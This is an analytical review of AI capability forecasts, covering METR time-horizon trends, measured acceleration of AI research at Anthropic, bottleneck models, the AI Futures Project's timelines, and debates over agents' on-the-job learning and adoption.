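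She may have revised her forecast too much. METR's November measurements reportedly show recent models completing tasks that take a person about a work week, which is close to her original 80th percentile. That figure is also rough, but the January forecast now looks less bad than it did in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% horizon instead in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected it to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 3.5 hours, and the public said 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the trend since 2019. At the faster rate since 2023, the horizon would reach nearly six hours.

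This forecast could still prove correct. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about four hours.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

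Cotra also chose ten tasks and estimated the chance that agents would be able to do each by the end of 2026. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), and GPT and Claude models did much of the research for the review.

AI systems did much better at mathematics than she expected. They solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which she had given an 80% chance. They also found proofs that might belong in a top journal, which she had given a 20% chance, although it wasn't clear that they could write the papers. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

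Progress on personal errands was slower. One of the tasks Cotra had put at 80% was organising a birthday party for about 20 children, including the invitations, replies, food, cake and dietary restrictions. She could not tell whether agents could do this. Claude Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. GPT Sol's answer contradicted this, and she leaned towards Sol's. She judged that planning a wedding for 100 guests, which she had put at 20%, was still far off, because companies had a strong incentive to offer this and she would have heard of the first success.

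Overall, she judged that the tasks were being achieved 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still have been about right, since they imply four successes among the first five tasks and one among the second five, which would be a plausible final count.

### Three dated claims about agents at work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Malo and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than a million public GitHub commits credited an AI tool in September 2025, when the 90% forecast came due. Many programmers don't credit the AI tools they use, but it is still hard to believe that AI was writing 90% of the world's code. The forecast may have been more accurate for code written inside Anthropic,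 but outsiders can't check that.

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and a company may set its goals high on purpose. The deadline has passed, but whether current models qualify depends on what an intern has to do. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts in TasteVal, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

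Gartner, a market research company, predicted in June 2025 that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of high costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. It is too early to judge this forecast. Doing so will require a list of the projects that existed at the start, since companies tend to announce new projects but drop old ones quietly. It would also help to know how often businesses cancel other software projects, because if that rate is also around 40%, the forecast could come true even if agent projects are no more likely to be cancelled than others.

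### Whether the errors form a pattern

Many people think that forecasts underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how soon AI will be useful. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. The forecasts about time horizons, LiveCodeBench Pro and mathematics fit this view, as does Weil's forecast about hotel bookings. The State of AI Report also predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by agents, and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. It graded this prediction as a miss.

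Both the *AI 2027* group and the AI Digest forecasters expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than models achieved. Cotra's own 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark but too low on annualised revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion and which reached about $30.5 billion. She noted that overestimating benchmark scores and underestimating revenue was the reverse of the usual pattern.

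The direction of the error depends partly on who is forecasting. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to set benchmark forecasts too high, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts set theirs too low. The same may be true of revenue, which forecasters underestimated in one case and overestimated in another. The overestimate was in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which sketched annual revenue of about $100 billion. In the spring of 2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found the companies well behind that, with OpenAI at about $25 billion or more and Anthropic at $19–20 billion.

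Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how useful agents are, because it includes chatbot subscriptions and because businesses may pay for tools before they know whether the tools help. But Claude Code's early sales suggest that programmers found agents worth paying for well before agents could reliably run errands.

The forecast errors depend more on the type of work than on whether the forecast was about a benchmark or everyday use. Forecasts about programming and mathematics have mostly come true on time or early since late 2025, while forecasts about personal assistants have mostly come true late or not at all. Automatic checks, which make training easier, work better for programs and proofs than for tasks like planning a birthday party. The main exception in programming is SWE-bench Verified in 2025. OSWorld is an exception among assistant tasks, because agents improved at simple computer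 use faster than forecasters expected.

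## The argument that capable agents will arrive soon

Forecasts that capable agents are near rest on trends more than on what today's agents can do. Their conclusion is that within a few years, agents will be able to do most of a remote worker's or personal assistant's job, to a standard an employer would accept and without a person supervising each task. Taking "a few years" to mean by the end of 2030 makes the claim testable. The argument has five premises:

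1. The length of task that agents can complete has grown exponentially.
2. That growth will continue or quicken.
3. Gains on tasks that a program can check carry over to messier work.
4. Consistency and learning on the job will follow.
5. Employers and consumers will put capable agents to use.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

METR's measurements are good evidence of exponential growth. The best 50% time horizon rose from a few seconds at most in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No correction that critics have proposed removes the trend.

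A month-long project is a reasonable bar for a remote worker, because someone who can handle one doesn't need daily instructions. Such a project takes a full-time employee about 167 hours. An agent with a horizon of *h* hours would reach that length after its horizon doubled log₂(167/*h*) times.

| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
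| 12 hours (50% success) | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | 29 months (July 2028) | 50 months (April 2030) |

All four dates fall before the end of 2030, but the starting point is uncertain. METR's interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so at the faster rate agents would reach the month-long project 5 to 20 months after February 2026.

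Growth since then has been close to the faster rate. A 12-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour week by September 2026 if it doubled every four months, or by February 2027 if it doubled every seven. Faisal cites a report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about 40 hours. Kinniment and colleagues, who made the new measurement, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

The 80% row matters more to an employer, who wouldn't keep someone who failed at half their projects. The 80% horizon may also be growing more slowly. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line for 50% success but on or slightly below the one for 80%. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons had returned to their earlier, slower slope after o3. If the 80% horizon is growing more slowly, April 2030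 is the most realistic date in the table.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes. Models' time horizons grew through most of that range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years was easy. But the horizon then rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.4 months over a range where each doubling should be a real improvement. METR's January suite had no tasks between 30 and 167 hours long, so what happens in that range is unknown.

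### Whether growth will continue or quicken

*METR Time Horizons* gives a good reason to expect a slowdown. Developers produced much of the recent growth by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of their computing power. They can't keep multiplying that share once it is large. Buying more chips helps only for a while, because continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The article's best guess was that in 2026 or 2027 time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months.

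The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that growth hadn't slowed yet. Even if it slowed immediately, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 167 hours in about 14 months, in early 2028. A slowdown would therefore weaken forecasts of 2027 more than the claim about 2030.

Some forecasters expect growth in the length of tasks agents can do to speed up by itself, because an agent with the planning and error-correction skills for a project lasting weeks should be able to handle one lasting months. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't work that way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't ready to guide a million-line project for years. The objection seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that agents will be able to do long tasks once they can do medium ones.

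Growth could also accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought this effect was still small. Anthropic's researchers had reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, but Todd preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Since research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. By November there was evidence of a much larger effect.

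### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

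The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends on how METR analyses the data. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

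METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about work that requires judgement.

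Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and ordinary growth otherwise, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

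Even so, METR had little reason to exaggerate, and the result was higher than well-informed outsiders had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones.

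### Whether bottlenecks will hold research back

If programming takes half of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law implies that even instant programming would only double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this limit is too strict. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, sensible researchers would have written at most twice as much code and spent the saved time on that work.

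Kwa starts with a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, in which a researcher's uplift is

*U* = *M*^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83.

A more general model adds σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other research work. At σ = 0, code is useless without the other work, and as σ rises, code becomes a better substitute for it.

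| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the coding speed-up and the share of time spent coding nearly offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a moderate speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

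The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 for simplicity. At 0.3, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 0.7 it would be 4.3. The eightfold figure may also be inflated. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers also now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work. If code is 1.5 times as wordy as before, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6.

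Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that a strict bottleneck is holding back coding, but one company's line count isn't enough to measure the uplift precisely.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's assessment to estimate how much research labour would have to speed up to double the overall pace of AI progress. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because larger training runs also contribute to progress. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about ten times. Anthropic's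 staff informally report about 12 times.

Ten is far above Kwa's 2.5. Some of the difference may be real growth, since Kwa used data from the spring and left out help with work other than coding. But METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own uplift. If the true figure is still near 2.5, then either Anthropic's progress hasn't doubled, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

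The answer affects how fast the process could accelerate itself. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Continued growth at the present rate would be enough for capable agents by 2030, so neither her case nor the broader argument depends on anything so extreme.

### How the AI Futures Project's model produces dates

The AI Futures Project directly models the feedback between AI and AI research. Its model tracks effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute produces better AI, which speeds up the research that makes algorithms more efficient. The group runs the model many times, varying the quantities it is unsure about, and the spread of results gives a probability for each possible arrival date.

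One important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to reach this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to make that estimate, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue.

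They prefer uplift, and explain it with a simpler calculation. It uses the gain above normal speed, which is 1 if AI makes programmers twice as fast. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that this gain was 1 in August 2026 and doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the starting speed-up were only 1.2 times, the upper estimate from METR's latest experiment, the calculation would give May 2029.

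Time horizons are harder to use because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa warns that another setting, which controls whether horizon growth speeds up by itself, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

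In August, all three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly encouraging, but the same few people chose the settings for each, so the methods aren't fully independent. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Lifland and colleagues then changed their minds because of METR's assessment. They kept only the simulated runs in which, by November 2026, AI had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May ruled out many of the fastest runs and so made the dates later. Simpler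 extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The February 2027 date deserves little weight by itself because it comes from a small set of runs that the authors had considered unlikely. They haven't reached a firm conclusion about what the model got wrong.

Kwa's simpler model, with eight adjustable quantities instead of 33, makes more cautious assumptions. In it, the work that AI can't yet do always limits the rest, and AI never automates research completely. It still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kwa published it in February, before METR's assessment, and assumed an uplift of between 1.33 and 2 times at the start of 2026. The choice between loose and strict bottlenecks can therefore account for several years of disagreement, but both models predict very capable AI researchers within a decade.

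### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

An agent that can do a month of software work may still be a poor assistant. The best evidence that software skills carry over to other work is that scores have also risen on messier tasks. For example, the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months.

The main objection is that time horizons apply only to the kind of work that testers measured. In an example from Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Epoch AI, researchers measuring horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have concluded that AI could already do tasks lasting hours or days. Chess programs of that time couldn't write a letter, so a long horizon in one field doesn't prove that AI has a long horizon in another. Today's models are much more general, since the same model can repair a program and search an inbox, so their gains may not be as narrow.

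Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked, which is also a reason to expect the gap to last. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

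Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on research tasks at OpenAI, which suggests how far agents' performance on real work could lag. If that lag stays the same size, it only delays the arrival of capable agents. Reaching a 167-hour horizon from 16 minutes takes 9.3 doublings. Counting from October 2026, agents would reach that horizon in November 2029 if it doubles every four months, or in early 2032 if it doubles every seven.

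A widening gap would be more serious. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the trend on real work is slower, the dates in the first table are little help in predicting when an agent could replace a remote worker. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and the tasks employees give agents may get harder as the agents improve. But these data are the most direct evidence available on whether the gains carry over to real work, and they count against the optimistic forecasts.

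### Whether agents will learn the job

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the extrapolated date by 14 to 23 months, so greater consistency may require only more time. But there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for learning on the job.

In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that capable agents are unlikely to arrive soon, mainly because language models don't learn from experience as people do. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts. He expected AI to take until 2032 to learn any office job as easily as a person does.

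AI companies pay for special training on skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. In December 2025, Patel also argued that this would be a waste if models were about to learn like people, because the models could soon pick up such skills at work.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that people should expect a decade of agents, not a year. He said agents couldn't remember what someone had told them, weren't good enough at using computers and lacked other basic abilities, and that fixing this would take about ten years. But in February 2026, he wrote that coding agents had basically started working the previous December. That was a big change in programming, though it didn't solve the memory problem he had described.

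One reply is that notes can help agents more than Patel's comparison suggests. In Learn2Play Bench, agents that could read records of their earlier attempts improved about as much as the best human player, though agents in simulated shops learned little from a year of trading. Another reply is that agents may not need to learn each job if developers train them on enough jobs in advance and release new models every few months. This could work for bookkeeping, which is similar in many companies, but less well for an assistant who has to know how one family or office does things.

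The third reply is that faster AI research could produce a new method of learning. *METR Time Horizons* lists progress on continual learning among the developments that could speed up growth. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the acceleration at Anthropic continuing, and no one can predict when a new method would be invented.

### Whether people will use capable agents

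The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the effects of AI will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Companies adopting agents would similarly have to change their procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

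Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, so their view is compatible with rapid improvement on benchmarks. It also doesn't directly contradict the conclusion that agents will be *able* to do most of a remote worker's job by 2030, since employers might not use a capable agent.

Slow adoption could also delay capability, however, because developers learn what an agent can't do partly by watching it fail at real work. Self-driving cars, for example, improved slowly because their makers had to collect experience on real roads without killing anyone.

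Patel has doubts about agents, but he rejects slow diffusion as an explanation for their limited use. He argues that an AI as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly. It could take just minutes to read everything a company had written, and an employer could copy one that had already done the job well, whereas hiring a person is slow and risky. He thinks companies haven't replaced office workers because the models still lack the necessary abilities.

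Evidence from programming supports his view. Claude Code's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between September 2025 and the following spring, to over $2.5 billion, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Companies adopted the tool quickly once it worked. But programmers can install a new tool themselves and undo most of its mistakes, which people can't do with an agent that handles payroll or medical records. So adoption will probably be faster for some jobs than for others, even if the agents are equally good at all of them.

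In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI recursively improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, from October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) question the goal of automating all human labour. They think AI could develop towards helping teams of people instead of replacing them, and that some attempts at full automation are unpromising for both technical and economic reasons.

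### Current forecasts

Forecasters use different milestones, few of which match the conclusion about remote workers and assistants. Lifland and colleagues' Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to be better than the best human experts at virtually every task, which is far more than a competent assistant needs.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one trained only on knowledge available in 1911 could discover general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a much less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. According to Digg, Legg gave it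 a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The largest survey of researchers dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

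| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
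| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Every task done better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |

The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased models, but they work for a company that benefits from high expectations. The survey's respondents had less of a stake in any one company, but they answered before most of today's agents existed, and a 69-year difference between their answers to two similar questions suggests that many hadn't thought carefully about dates. None of these forecasts is a reliable guide to when an agent will be able to run someone's household or do their office job.

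### The premises on which the sides differ

The two sides mostly agree that measured task lengths have grown exponentially. Patel and Karpathy mainly doubt agents' ability to learn, and Patel expects people to adopt agents quickly once they can. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slow even if capabilities keep improving. Naam objects that benchmark gains are a poor guide to real work. Evidence against one of these objections may therefore not address the others.

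The argument requires several of the disputed premises to be true at once. If continued growth, gains carrying over and agents learning on the job each had an 80% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be only 51%. They aren't independent, because much faster AI research would make all three more likely. That is why METR's assessment changed some people's forecasts so much.

The AI Futures Project and Narayanan both accept that AI-driven research could change everything. They disagree mainly about how strong the feedback is and how quickly its results would spread beyond the laboratory. Kwa's two analyses show that the strength of the feedback is still uncertain. The line count suggests that coding isn't a strict bottleneck at Anthropic, but experiments still need computing power, and METR's evidence about what else might limit the research is mostly hidden.
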